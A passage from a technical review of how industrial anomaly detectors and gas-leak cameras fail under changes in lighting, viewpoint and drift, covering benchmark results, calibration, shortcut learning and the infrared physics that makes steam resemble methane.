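Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, tested whether detectors fail because scores move between capture conditions or because good and defective products are misordered within a condition. They used images of products with missing, extra or wrongly combined parts, such as a compartment containing two pushpins instead of one. They darkened the images by up to 60% or shrank them by up to 15%, neither of which makes a good product defective. The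 SALAD detector had an AUROC of 96.4% on the original images. It averaged 85.6% when each altered condition was tested separately, but only 62.3% when the conditions were mixed. Most of its loss therefore came from scores that moved between conditions, which a separate threshold for each condition could recover. The CSAD detector lost most of its accuracy within single conditions. Changing the threshold cannot fix this, because some good products already score as more anomalous than defective ones.

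At the strongest settings, both detectors gave most normal images a higher score than the median defective image had received before the change. Efe and Temizel altered the images with software, but real low light also adds sensor noise and uneven illumination.

Thai and Nguyen (2026), in *How Many Categories Are Enough?*, measured the false-positive rate by taking four normal images of each product and raising an alarm whenever a new image scored higher than all four. If nothing has changed, a normal image should score highest of the five, and so raise a false alarm, about 20% of the time. On MVTec AD, a public set of product images, the rate was 21.2% for unaltered images and 21.4% after a change in brightness and contrast, but it rose to 34.1% with added random noise and 33.6% with strong JPEG compression. On VisA, another public set, the rate stayed between 13% and 15% under all four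 changes they tried.

The increase also varied across products. Under noise, the median false-positive rate across MVTec AD products was 21.5%, but a quarter of the products had rates of about 48% or more. False positives tended to increase more for products whose scores rose more. This supports the calculation above, although some of the correlation is automatic because the alarms come from the same scores. A change in imaging conditions therefore does not always raise scores, and an obvious change may have less effect than a faint one.

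### Why lighting effects cannot simply be subtracted

The feature residual, *r*, is the difference between a patch's features and normal ones. PatchCore measures it from the nearest stored vector. Other detectors train a second network to predict the features of normal images and use its prediction error as the residual.

Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026), in *NFAD*, write the residual under distribution shift as a sum:

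*r* = *r*<sub>int</sub> + *r*<sub>nui</sub>

The intrinsic part, *r*<sub>int</sub>, comes from the object itself, such as a scratch on its surface. The nuisance part, *r*<sub>nui</sub>, comes from changes in imaging conditions such as illumination or background. For a defect-free object under a new lamp, the intrinsic part may be close to zero while the nuisance part is large. The detector computes one score from the total, so the change in lighting alone can trigger an alarm.

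An obvious remedy would be to find the directions in which lighting moves the features and remove everything that lies along them. This would leave defects intact if they moved the features in other directions. Cao and colleagues tested whether they do:

1. They altered normal images without altering the object. Some alterations changed brightness, contrast, colour temperature or shading, and others replaced the background.
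2. They recorded how each alteration moved the feature vectors, which had 768 numbers per patch.
3. They kept the 16 strongest directions for lighting and the 16 strongest for background. Together these form a 32-dimensional nuisance subspace, *V*.
4. They calculated what share of each residual's energy, meaning its squared length, lay in that subspace:

*f* = ‖*VV*<sup>T</sup>*r*‖² / ‖*r*‖²

In two dimensions, suppose lighting moves features horizontally and a scratch produces a residual of 3 horizontally and 4 vertically. The residual has a length of 5, and its horizontal component holds 36% (9/25) of its energy. Removing the horizontal component eliminates the lighting effect but also shortens the scratch's residual from 5 to 4.

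On vision transformers, the nuisance subspace contained 37 to 48% of the energy of residuals from defective patches and 32 to 44% for normal patches. A random 32-dimensional subspace would contain about 4%. On an older convolutional network, the nuisance subspace contained 18.5% for both types of patch, compared with 4.8% expected by chance.

Exceeding the chance level is weak evidence, because a trained network's features tend to vary mainly along a few directions, and two unrelated changes could overlap by more than 4%. Defective and normal patches might also be similar because the same lighting affected both. To address this, Cao and colleagues subtracted the average normal residual from the average defective one, which cancels any effect common to both groups. On the transformers, 49 to 66% of the remaining difference still lay in the nuisance subspace. Much of what distinguishes a defect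 from sound material therefore lies in directions that lighting and background also change. This is physically plausible, because a dent in bare metal is visible mainly through its effect on reflected light.

The detector observes only the total *r*, and many combinations of defect and lighting could have produced it. Removing the whole subspace doesn't isolate the effect of a new lamp either. In tests on images of aircraft engine blades, it removed 44% of the energy in normal patches under changed illumination and 40% under the same imaging conditions as in training, so most of what it removed was present without any shift.

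Removing the subspace can still improve the ranking of whole images. Under changed illumination, defective patches had residuals 1.85 times as large as normal patches before the removal and 1.81 times as large afterwards, so the contrast between them barely changed. The method is less suitable for deciding whether a patch shows a defect or a lighting effect. Cao and colleagues use the fact that lighting usually changes a large area while defects are small, but a spot of glare or a drop of oil can be as small as a defect.

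### Shortcuts and forced choices in supervised models

Supervised models are also prone to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that separates the classes in the training data but has no necessary connection with the event the model is meant to detect.

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 clips with gas plumes and 1,000 without. A model could learn to recognise how gas absorbs infrared light, or it could learn that anything drifting across the picture is gas. Both rules correctly classify all 2,000 clips and test clips from the same source, so a perfect test result does not show which rule the model has learned.

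At a new site, 99 of 100 plumes are steam. The drift rule raises an alarm for all 100, so its recall is still 100%, but 99 of the alarms are false positives and its precision is 1%.

Adding a few steam clips to the training set may not be enough. If 50 of the 1,000 clips without gas show steam, the drift rule is still right on 1,950 of 2,000 clips, or 97.5%. At the new site, even a model that detects all the gas and correctly rejects 90% of steam plumes would raise about ten false alarms for each real one, because steam is so common there. A model can learn a better rule only if the camera records a difference between steam and gas.

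Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, documented a comparable failure in medical images. They combined 2,597 older chest X-rays of patients without COVID-19 with 535 images from a newer collection that included patients with and without the disease, then trained a classifier on features from an existing network. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It classified every image from the older source correctly, but its false-positive rate in the newer collection was 40%. An analysis of the features showed that the network represented X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar partly because of text printed on them. This was not apparent from the overall accuracy because the source of an image alone was enough to classify most of the test set.

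Anomaly detectors can also depend on irrelevant cues. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) compared the pixels that influenced each detector's score with the pixels marked as defective. Every detector in the study relied on the wrong cues in at least some cases.

A classifier is also limited by the classes it knows. Many classifiers produce one number per class and convert these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function. For "gas" and "no gas", with outputs *a* and *b*,

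P(gas) = e<sup>*a*</sup> / (e<sup>*a*</sup> + e<sup>*b*</sup>)

The two probabilities always add up to 100%, so the classifier cannot output "neither". They depend only on the difference between *a* and *b*, so outputs of −4 and −8 give the same 98% probability of gas as outputs of 4 and 0. If a steam cloud resembles the training examples of gas only slightly, but resembles an empty scene even less, the classifier can label it as gas with high confidence. Some object detectors score each class separately, so their scores don't have to add up to 100%, but they also learned to score from the objects and backgrounds in their training set.

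### Does confidence fall on unfamiliar input?

Earlier studies found that neural networks were overconfident and that distribution shift made this worse, so a model's confidence may not drop when conditions change, even though an operator might expect it to. Researchers test this by measuring calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) attributes poor calibration under distribution shift to fine visual detail, which networks often use as a shortcut and which is mainly what the shift alters.

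Some recent networks do not follow this pattern. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested six networks on ImageNet and on 97 shifted versions of it, most of them synthetically corrupted. Three established networks became more overconfident as the corruption increased. Three newer ones (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) were underconfident on ordinary images, and their calibration improved under shift. On ImageNet-V2, where the shift is real rather than synthetic, the average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank by 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points for the newer networks and grew by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older ones.

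Confidence still rose relative to accuracy in both groups. The newer networks could tolerate this because they started out underconfident, but an engineer can accidentally remove that margin by recalibrating a model on familiar images. This is often done with methods such as temperature scaling, which divides the outputs by a constant before the softmax. For ConvNeXt, it reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy on ordinary images from 9.4 to 1.6 percentage points. But under the two most severe levels of corruption, every recalibration method that Hekler and colleagues tried left EVA worse calibrated than no recalibration did.

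Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on tasks ranging from satellite images to mammograms. Classifiers that started from a large pretrained network were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted data. The choice of network therefore matters, but networks may rank differently in a factory. In Hekler and colleagues' tests on four medical datasets, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation.

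A classifier can also keep giving normal images low scores when the lighting changes. Efe and Temizel trained one on normal images and on artificial anomalies made by editing those images. Even when the training images were not varied in brightness or size, almost none of the normal test images scored above the median defective image. They suggest that a lighting change partly cancels out because it affects the evidence for both classes alike, though they did not isolate the cause.

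Overconfidence under shift is thus common but not inevitable. The evidence that it can be avoided is weaker for a steam cloud shown to a model trained only on gas and empty scenes. In the studies by Hekler, Roschewitz and their colleagues, the shifted images still belonged to classes the models had been trained on, so good calibration there does not imply low confidence on an object outside those classes.

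Confidence can also mislead even when every image resembles the training data. Suppose a model is well calibrated on data in which half the cases are leaks, and it gives a leak a 90% probability, or odds of nine to one. If leaks make up only 1% of cases at the site and nothing else has changed, the odds become 9 × 1/99, or one to eleven, and the correct probability is about 8%. The model will still output 90% unless someone adjusts it for the new base rate.

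### When shift causes misses

A shift that lowers scores produces misses instead of false alarms. In the bell-curve example, with defective parts three standard deviations above good ones, the threshold of 2.33 gives a recall of 75%. If all scores fall by one standard deviation, the false-positive rate drops from 1% to 0.04% and recall drops to 37%. If they rise by one standard deviation instead, recall increases to 95%, so the shift would look like an improvement in a test that used only defective parts.

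Kauffmann and colleagues found such a fall in scores after a change that most engineers would consider harmless. They tested a simple anomaly detector that compares images pixel by pixel, and changed only the software that resized the images. The new software improved image quality by smoothing away jagged edges, but this also removed fine detail that the detector's scores had partly depended on. All scores fell, and the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. PatchCore also lost accuracy, but less.

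Whether a change to an image raises or lowers its anomaly score depends on the detector as well as the image, so the effect has to be measured by scoring normal images before and after the change. The effect of noise in Thai and Nguyen's tests on MVTec AD is consistent with added detail raising scores, but lost detail does not always lower them. Darkening reduces contrast, yet it raised the scores of normal images in Efe and Temizel's tests.

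A supervised model misses events when a shortcut it learned stops working. A model that learned to associate gas with drifting movement could overlook gas that collects in still air. Concept shift can also cause misses. If the customer tightens the scratch limit from 0.5 mm back to 0.2 mm, a model trained under the looser limit will pass parts that are now defective.

Correcting for one shift can also cause missed defects after the next. Suppose staff respond to the brighter lamp by raising the threshold by one standard deviation, which brings the false-positive rate back to 1% and recall back to 75%. If they later reinstall the old type of lamp without resetting the threshold, false positives almost disappear, but the system finds only 37% of the defects.

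## How much do detectors lose when lighting, background and viewpoint change?

Many published scores for anomaly detectors come from MVTec AD and VisA, two collections of product photographs in which lighting, background and viewpoint hardly vary. MVTec AD, from the software company MVTec, has over 5,000 images of 15 objects and textures. Bao, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *MIAD* that its photographers worked indoors under controlled conditions, so images of the same product are aligned almost pixel for pixel and have a clean background. VisA covers 12 types of product, and some of its images contain several objects. Cao and colleagues describe the set-ups of both as highly standardised, with little variation in pose or illumination.

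*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best methods now differ by less than one percentage point at locating defects in MVTec AD images. Differences that small may come from the randomness of training. The test set also has only 467 normal images, or about 31 per product. A detector that flagged none of the 31 could still have a false-positive rate as high as 9%, at 95% confidence. In the factory with 9,990 good parts a day, that rate would mean about 900 false calls daily.

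Bao and colleagues tested how much tidy conditions matter, using computer-generated images of witness marks, the painted lines that show whether a bolt has turned. Leading detectors reached an AUROC of 0.99 on an indoor version of the scene. Changing the viewpoint, background or surface condition lowered the score, and combining the changes made the task harder still. Rendered images let researchers change one factor and hold the rest constant, but rendered dust and rust may differ from real dust and rust.

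### Aero-engine blades

AeBAD, a set of photographs of real aircraft engine blades and full-size replicas, tests the same kinds of change with a real camera. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Industrial Anomaly Detection with Domain Shift*, built it because inspectors examine blades through small openings in the engine, and the position of the opening determines the view and the light.

The main part, AeBAD-S, shows single blades. Its 521 training images show only undamaged blades, photographed from one range of camera positions against black, grey or blue backgrounds. One of the four test subsets repeats the training conditions, and the other three change the background, the lighting or the viewpoint. For the viewpoint subset, the researchers moved the camera to positions that mirror those used in training. Defects range from small grooves on the edge of a blade to missing pieces.

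Zhang and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each subset:

| | Same conditions | New background | New lighting | New viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal / defective test images | 230 / 459 | 93 / 212 | 75 / 198 | 92 / 280 |
| PatchCore | 75.2% | 74.1% | 74.6% | 60.1% |
| Reverse Distillation | 82.4% | 84.3% | 85.5% | 71.9% |
| NSA | 66.5% | 48.8% | 55.5% | 55.9% |
| DRAEM | 64.0% | 62.1% | 61.6% | 62.3% |
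| MMR | 85.6% | 84.4% | 88.8% | 79.9% |

Reverse Distillation uses a second network's prediction error as its score. Zhang and colleagues' MMR learns to predict the features of hidden patches from the visible ones. NSA and DRAEM learn from artificial defects.

The three methods that rely on pretrained features (PatchCore, Reverse Distillation and MMR) lost between 6 and 15 percentage points when the viewpoint changed, but about one point at most when the background or lighting changed. Reverse Distillation and MMR scored about three points higher under new lighting. The subsets contain different images, so the defects in the lighting subset may be easier to find, or the new light may make them more visible. Differences of a few points between subsets are therefore weak evidence of the shift's effect.

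False positives could have become common under new lighting even though the losses were small. Each AUROC is calculated within a single subset, so it would not change if all of that subset's scores rose by the same amount. Zhang and colleagues report that the scores of normal areas rose under shift for every method they first examined, producing many false positives. They show this with colour-coded score maps but do not give a false-positive rate at a fixed threshold.

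They also measured how well each detector located the defects, using per-region overlap. This is the average share of each defective region that the detector marks, so small and large defects count equally. Under the new viewpoint, PatchCore's overlap score fell by 5.5 points (from 89.5% to 84.0%), while its AUROC for whole images fell by 15.1 points. A bright spot on the edge of an undamaged blade adds few wrongly marked pixels, but its score becomes the score of the whole image and can be enough to reject the blade.

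A second part of the collection, AeBAD-V, contains videos of blades rotating on their disc. The training videos come from four viewpoints and the test videos from three others. PatchCore scored 71.1%, 86.0% and 55.1% on the three test videos. It did better on the second than on the first, even though the first has a viewpoint similar to one in training, so distance from the training viewpoints alone does not explain the results. No test video repeats the training conditions, so it is impossible to calculate how much the new viewpoints lowered the scores.

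Later papers often summarise AeBAD by comparing detectors' scores on it with their scores on other datasets. *SPARC* (Han, Chu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a way to recalibrate detectors, quotes PatchCore's AUROC as 99.1% on MVTec AD and 71.0% on AeBAD-S. Both figures match the original papers, but the second is an average over four subsets, one of which has no shift. PatchCore scored only 75.2% on that unshifted subset, so about 24 of the 28 points between the two datasets are not due to changes in background, light or viewpoint.

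Those 24 points reflect other differences between the datasets. The blades appear at different sizes and positions, even in training, and some of their defects are tiny. Han and colleagues also say that such gaps combine shift with differences in products, defects and image geometry. The comparison within AeBAD-S gives a better estimate of the loss from shift, which is 15 points for viewpoint and about one point each for background and lighting.

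### Eight products under changing light

MVTec AD 2 isolates the effect of lighting more cleanly. It has more than 8,000 high-resolution images of eight products: cans, fabric, fruit jelly, rice, sheet metal, vials, wall plugs and walnuts. Heckler-Kram and colleagues chose scenes that earlier collections lacked, including transparent and overlapping objects, products whose normal appearance varies widely, and very small defects. A piece of plastic in the rice may cover less than 0.1% of the image.

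All training and validation images show normal products under regular lighting. One private test set uses the same lighting. According to MVTec, a second shows the same scenes under varied lighting, so the products and their defects stay the same. *SuperAD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists the variations as underexposure, overexposure and additional light sources.

Each image in the second private set has lighting chosen at random from four to six conditions, including the regular lighting. If all are equally likely, between a sixth and a quarter of the images have no shift. The measured loss therefore averages results under changed and unchanged lighting, and is probably smaller than the loss under new lighting alone.

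Researchers submit their results to a server that holds the correct answers. Besides a score for every pixel, they must submit a map with a threshold already applied. The main measure is the F1 score of the marked pixels:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

False positives lower this measure sharply when defects are small. Suppose a defect covers 0.1% of an image, and a detector marks the whole defect but also 5% of the normal pixels. Recall is 100%, but precision is about 2% and the F1 score is about 4%.

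*From Benchmarks to Reality* (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for seven existing methods. PatchCore's F1 fell only 8% in relative terms, from 3.7% under regular lighting to 3.4% under mixed lighting, but it was already close to zero. MSFlow, which estimates how probable an image's features are among normal products, had the highest F1 under regular lighting at 21.8%, but fell to 9.0% under mixed lighting. EfficientAD fell from 15.4% to 8.0%.

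The losses also varied by product. EfficientAD's F1 dropped from 15.0% to 0.5% on rice, but only from 30.5% to 26.5% on vials. A single average for "lighting shift" is therefore a poor guide to how a new lamp would affect a particular factory's product.

Han and colleagues also quote region overlap scores for PatchCore of 92.7% on MVTec AD and 53.8% on MVTec AD 2. The lower score is consistent with the MVTec AD 2 paper, where all the methods tested averaged below 60%. The overlap score is an average over a range of thresholds, up to the one at which the detector marks a chosen share of normal pixels as defective. Han and colleagues give this limit as 30%, but the *SuperAD* paper gives it as 5% for the same 53.8% score. A stricter limit lowers a detector's score, so the 39-point gap is meaningful only if the same limit was used for both datasets.

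Repeating the test can also change the result. Han and colleagues ran PatchCore with a limit of 30%, and it scored 42.8% on MVTec AD 2. On AeBAD-S, their run gave an AUROC of 64.1%, compared with 71.0% in the original paper. Differences in settings or test images could explain the gap, and they can matter as much as many of the lighting effects.

Even if the two overlap figures are comparable, the difference between them reflects harder products as well as any effect of lighting. PatchCore's F1 was 3.7% under regular lighting, which suggests that the products alone were enough to make it fail.

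### Has the gap narrowed?

The VAND challenge, an annual competition in visual anomaly detection, used MVTec AD 2 in 2025. The 2024 contest had tested robustness on MVTec AD images altered with software, so the 2025 contest was the first in the series to use real changes in lighting. Competitors could train only on normal images. The table compares the five valid entries with four of the earlier methods.

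| Method | F1, regular lighting | F1, mixed lighting | Share of F1 lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% | 8% |
| Reverse Distillation | 18.1% | 16.7% | 8% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4% | 8.0% | 48% |
| MSFlow | 21.8% | 9.0% | 59% |
| ISVL (first place) | 53.8% | 51.4% | 4% |
| RoBiS | 51.0% | 46.5% | 9% |
| ASEG | 50.4% | 44.5% | 12% |
| SuperAD | 47.8% | 43.2% | 10% |
| Filter-Former | 44.4% | 39.7% | 11% |

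Accuracy improved much more than robustness. All five entries at least doubled the best earlier score under regular lighting, and their scores didn't collapse as those of MSFlow and EfficientAD had. But only the winner lost a smaller share of its score than Reverse Distillation had. The organisers consider the task far from solved.

Three products account for about 95% of SuperAD's total loss. Its F1 fell from 17.3% to 1.9% on cans, from 77.4% to 65.3% on fabric and from 13.7% to 6.7% on wall plugs. Its scores on rice, sheet metal and walnuts hardly changed. Its developers also show false positives on air bubbles and bright reflections.

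The contest gave competitors help that a factory would not have. SuperAD set its threshold using the public test images, which include labelled defects and changed lighting. Some teams used a different type of model for each product. Each account could make two submissions a week for about seven weeks, which allowed some tuning against the hidden answers. None of the entries reported its running time or memory use, although all processed large images and most used large pretrained networks.

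By contrast, SuperAD's F1 for classifying whole images as good or defective rose from 70.2% under regular lighting to 74.4% under mixed lighting. F1 can rise even when false positives increase. Suppose a detector checks 50 defective and 50 good products and flags 35 of the defective ones and 15 of the good ones, for an F1 of 70%. If new lighting raises its scores so that it flags 45 defective and 26 good products, F1 rises to 74%, but the false-positive rate also rises, from 30% to 52%. SuperAD's actual counts may differ, and F1 alone doesn't show whether its false-positive rate changed.

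The challenge's other track shows that even a poor detector can get a high F1 score. Competitors had to find both surface defects and errors such as a misplaced part, using between one and eight normal images per product. The organisers calculated F1 at the best possible threshold. The winner scored 93.6%, but a model that guessed at random scored 77.3%.

Researchers have since reported further gains, mostly with other measures. In Han and colleagues' tests, the strongest detector on MVTec AD 2 had an AUROC of 70.9% without adjustment and 85.8% after adjustment with eight normal images from the new conditions. The same detector scored 98.1% on VisA without adjustment. On AeBAD-S, Cao and colleagues report 91.0%, up from 84.7% for MMR in 2023. The gap has narrowed on MVTec AD 2 and AeBAD-S, but detectors still do worse on them than on the older collections.

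### Gradual drift

In AeBAD and MVTec AD 2, conditions change in one step, whereas a lamp or lens in a factory may deteriorate over months. Weatherly and Lin built a benchmark for gradual drift by altering photographs of magnetic tiles in ten steps of increasing strength. They ran three separate tests:

- **Colour:** changes in brightness, contrast and saturation grow from at most 5% to as much as 50%.
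- **Blur:** the picture gradually loses focus, as it might with an ageing sensor or lens.
- **Geometry:** rotation grows from about 2° to 20°, along with shifts, changes of scale and skewing.

At each step, every method learned from normal images from that step. DNE, IUF and UCAD are designed to learn new conditions without forgetting old ones. PatchCore and EfficientAD also received 100 normal images from earlier steps. DINOSaur, Weatherly and Lin's own method, stores a separate memory bank for each step and compares each patch only with stored patches from nearby positions. The table gives the AUROC after the last step, averaged over all ten, with recall in brackets.

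| Method | Colour | Blur | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSaur | 92.8% (86%) | 89.1% (68%) | 51.9% (5%) |
| PatchCore | 83.6% (53%) | 83.2% (69%) | 50.9% (4%) |
| UCAD | 56.6% (14%) | 58.2% (14%) | 48.0% (11%) |
| EfficientAD | 56.5% (8%) | 56.6% (5%) | 51.0% (5%) |
| DNE | 52.0% (31%) | 55.5% (6%) | 48.0% (34%) |
| IUF | 52.1% (29%) | 51.6% (4%) | 52.5% (5%) |

Few of these results can be read as losses caused by drift. EfficientAD also scored only 52.9% on ordinary MVTec AD images when it learned the products one after another, so its failure probably has more to do with sequential learning or the researchers' setup than with drift. Weatherly and Lin did measure how much each method forgot, and under colour drift PatchCore forgot nothing and improved by about four points on the earlier steps.

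Under geometric drift, every method scored close to chance. Weatherly and Lin attribute this to disrupted spatial relationships between patches. But with an average near 50%, the methods probably did poorly even on the first steps, which rotate the tiles by only a few degrees. They had also learned from normal images with the same rotation. Rotating an image leaves empty areas at its edges. Weatherly and Lin say these areas dominate the pixel-level scores, and they may have affected the image scores too. PatchCore's 60.1% on AeBAD-S is better evidence about a real change of viewpoint, but it is also a low score.

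The benchmark also contains indirect evidence about false positives. Weatherly and Lin set each threshold at the 97.5th percentile of the training scores, which should flag about 2.5% of normal images. Under colour drift, DINOSaur had an accuracy of 83.6% and a recall of 86.1%. Accuracy is a weighted average of recall and the share of normal images passed. Since accuracy was lower than recall, that share must have been below 83.6%, so the false-positive rate was above 16%.

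Using training images to set the threshold is more likely than drift to be the main cause of these false positives. The same calculation gives a false-positive rate of about 17% or more on MVTec AD, where the products do not drift. The memory bank already contains many of the training images' patches, so those images score lower than new normal images do. Deng's procedure avoids this by using separate calibration images.

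### What the benchmarks leave out

A factory usually runs one detector with one threshold for weeks, without giving it new normal images at every stage of a drift. None of these benchmarks measures how many false alarms that would cause. AeBAD-S reports no false-positive rate, the VAND rankings use F1, and the gradual-drift benchmark retrains its detectors or rebuilds their memory banks at each step.

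The benchmark images have no realistic order in time, so they cannot show whether false alarms would occur steadily or all in one afternoon, for example because of a loose lamp. Each benchmark also covers only some of the changes. MVTec AD 2 varies the lighting but not the background or viewpoint, and AeBAD covers only one type of object.

Newer datasets address part of this. *Robust AD* (Pemula, Zhang and Dabeer, 2025) introduces real images with changes in lighting, pose and background, because earlier robustness tests relied on synthetic alterations. *ReinAD* uses images from active production lines and unaligned image pairs. More realistic images make the scores more relevant, but measuring false alarms over time also requires a fixed threshold and a long, unbroken record of normal production.

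Such a record needs many more normal images than these test sets provide. The lighting subset of AeBAD-S has 75, but supporting a claim of a 0.1% false-positive rate takes about 3,000. The example factory produces that many good parts in less than a third of a day.

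## Why does steam look like leaking gas to a camera?

A cloud of steam and a plume of methane can change a pixel in a gas camera's image by the same amount, so the camera can raise a false alarm even when the light and viewpoint stay the same. The detectors tested on AeBAD and MVTec AD 2, by contrast, lost accuracy when the light or viewpoint changed.

### How gas becomes visible

Optical gas imaging (OGI) means filming in an infrared band that the target gas absorbs. According to *The Science Behind Optical Gas Imaging*, by the camera manufacturer FLIR, cameras for methane commonly work between 3 and 5 micrometres, and cameras for sulphur hexafluoride between 8 and 12. A filter narrows the band further. For example, the filter in the GF320 camera passes only 3.2 to 3.4 micrometres (FLIR, 2019).

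Most gas cameras supply no light of their own. They record the infrared radiation that a background, such as a wall, gives off. A plume in front of the wall absorbs part of this radiation and adds some of its own, so the radiance at a pixel changes by

Δ*L* = (1 − *τ*) × [*B*(*T*<sub>g</sub>) − *L*<sub>b</sub>]

- *L*<sub>b</sub> is the background's radiance, meaning the radiation that reaches the pixel when there is no plume.
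- *τ* is the plume's transmittance, the share of that radiation that passes through it. The plume absorbs the rest, 1 − *τ*.
- *T*<sub>g</sub> is the plume's temperature, and *B*(*T*<sub>g</sub>) is the radiance of a perfect emitter at that temperature. A gas that absorbs 10% of the radiation in a band also emits 10% of what a perfect emitter would, which is why 1 − *τ* multiplies both terms.

A plume looks dark if it emits less radiation than it absorbs from the background, and bright if it emits more. If the wall behind it is a perfect emitter at the same temperature as the gas, emission and absorption balance and the plume disappears, however dense it is. Real walls also reflect their surroundings, so the contrast vanishes when the gas matches the wall's apparent temperature, which may differ from its true temperature.

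For small temperature differences, radiance rises almost in proportion to temperature, and the equation becomes

apparent temperature change ≈ (1 − *τ*) × (*T*<sub>g</sub> − *T*<sub>b</sub>)

where *T*<sub>b</sub> is the background's apparent temperature. FLIR gives the GF320's noise as 0.015 K. With a difference of 10 K between gas and wall, a plume that absorbs 0.15% of the radiation therefore changes the pixel by as much as the noise does. With a difference of 0.5 K, it would have to absorb 3%.

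Measured detection limits follow the same pattern. *Detection Limits of Optical Gas Imaging* (2020) reports that a camera's ability to detect a leak drops rapidly as the temperature difference approaches zero from either side, and changes relatively little beyond about 5 °C. *Gasformer* (2024), which describes a system for imaging methane from livestock, gives a minimum difference of 3 °C for another FLIR camera, the GF77.

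### Vapour, droplets and a single band

Steam contains water vapour, a gas invisible to the eye, and liquid droplets that form as the vapour cools. The droplets make up the white cloud above a vent. *Interference Factors and Compensation Methods when Using Infrared Thermography for Temperature Measurement* (2025) makes a similar distinction. Water vapour molecules, like methane molecules, absorb infrared when they vibrate, whereas a mist can transmit, reflect and emit it.

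A gas absorbs at many separate wavelengths and lets radiation through between them. FLIR's measure of gas contrast is roughly the share of radiation a gas absorbs, averaged over the camera's band. In one example, gas at a concentration of 10% along a one-metre path has a contrast of 0.575 in a band 0.2 micrometres wide, so more than 40% of the radiation gets through. The water droplets in steam absorb and scatter across the whole band. A spectrometer could detect this difference, but a single-band camera records only the total for the band at each pixel.

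That number depends on both absorption and temperature difference, and many combinations of the two give the same result. The first two rows of this table show a methane plume and a steam cloud that look equally bright. The other two rows show what might happen on a cool morning, when the leaking gas is almost as cold as the wall and the steam is still hot.

| Plume | Share of radiation absorbed | Warmer than background by | Apparent change |
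|---|---|---|---|
| Methane | 10% | 10 K | 1 K |
| Steam | 50% | 2 K | 1 K |
| Methane, cool morning | 10% | 0.5 K | 0.05 K |
| Steam, cool morning | 50% | 20 K | 10 K |

On the cool morning, the steam changes the image 200 times as much as the methane does. A threshold low enough to detect the leak would also detect the steam. A camera can therefore be most likely to miss gas in the same conditions that make steam stand out most.

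Whether a plume looks dark or bright can sometimes help distinguish gas from steam. In front of a sunlit wall, cool gas looks dark and hot steam tends to look bright, but against a cold sky both look bright. Steam droplets also scatter radiation from the surroundings towards the camera, which can make warm steam look cold. For example, a steam cloud might transmit 50% of the wall's radiation, have an emissivity of 30% and scatter the remaining 20% from a cold sky. If the droplets are 10 K warmer than the wall and the sky appears 30 K colder, the emission adds 3 K and the scattering subtracts 6 K. The steam then looks 3 K colder than the wall, as a cool gas might.

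A second band in which methane absorbs little would provide another equation, and multispectral cameras use this idea. But even Hagen's ten-band camera can mistake evaporating steam for methane.

### What shape and movement add

Over several frames, a camera records shape and movement as well as brightness. Gas from a leak usually spreads downwind from a fixed source, has soft edges and keeps changing shape. These features distinguish it from a truck or a hot pipe, but steam from a vent has all of them too.

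The way a plume fades is somewhat more informative. Steam droplets evaporate once enough dry air has mixed in, so the cloud may end abruptly, while gas thins out until its contrast falls below the camera's noise. But both distances depend on the weather. In cold, humid air a steam cloud can drift a long way, and in hot, dry air it may vanish within a few metres, as a small leak would.

Movement helps a model find faint gas. Zhao and Du (2025), in *Fine-Grained Spatial-Temporal Perception for Gas Leak Segmentation*, outlined the gas by hand in 14 videos of methane releases and trained a network to reproduce the outlines. They scored it by intersection over union (IoU), the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. The network scored 0.291 without its two special modules, 0.313 with only the module for spatial detail, 0.383 with only the module that compares neighbouring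 frames, and 0.399 with both.

Most of the gain thus came from movement, but this does not mean that movement distinguishes gas from other drifting things. The videos come from GasVid, which contains no steam. Some show clouds, which Zhao and Du note look similar to leaks. In the two cloudy test videos, competing models produced wrong or misplaced outlines.

Software that looks for movement often uses background subtraction, which compares each frame with a picture of the empty scene. Wang built that picture from the median of the previous 210 frames, or 14 seconds. A slow cloud becomes part of the background and disappears from the result, but steam that billows from second to second remains.

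### The manufacturer's list

In slides presented to the US Environmental Protection Agency in 2020, FLIR listed things that had caused false alarms in gas cameras. The table groups most of them by what they change in the scene.

| What changes | Causes on FLIR's list |
|---|---|
| Something semi-transparent enters the line of sight | Steam and other water, condensing or not; low, fast-moving clouds; exhaust gases; other hydrocarbons and gases that absorb in the same band |
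| The background's radiance changes | Sun reflections; shadows of clouds |
| A solid object covers the background | Birds, trucks, people, flags, swaying grass |

FLIR also lists supersonic jets, along with convection and humidity variations in the air against smooth surfaces. Convection can warm or cool patches of a wall in a pattern that moves with the wind, much like a thin plume.

A cloud's shadow can look like a leak even when no gas or steam is present. If the shadow lowers the apparent temperature of a wall by 1 K, the pixel changes by the same amount as it would for a plume that absorbs 10% of the radiation and is 10 K colder than the wall. Exhaust is a less clear case because it may contain unburned fuel, so the camera can correctly detect hydrocarbons in the air when no pipe is leaking.

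FLIR's list is good evidence that these false alarms happen, because a manufacturer has no obvious reason to invent weaknesses in its own products. But the list gives no counts, so it doesn't show what share of them steam causes. FLIR also concludes that false alarms "can be understood and reduced" but doesn't report a measured reduction.

### GasNet and its gas-free frames

Wang's 2019 network, GasNet, was an early attempt to use software instead of a human operator to assess gas images. People still often quote its reported accuracy of up to 99%, so it matters what its examples without leaks contained.

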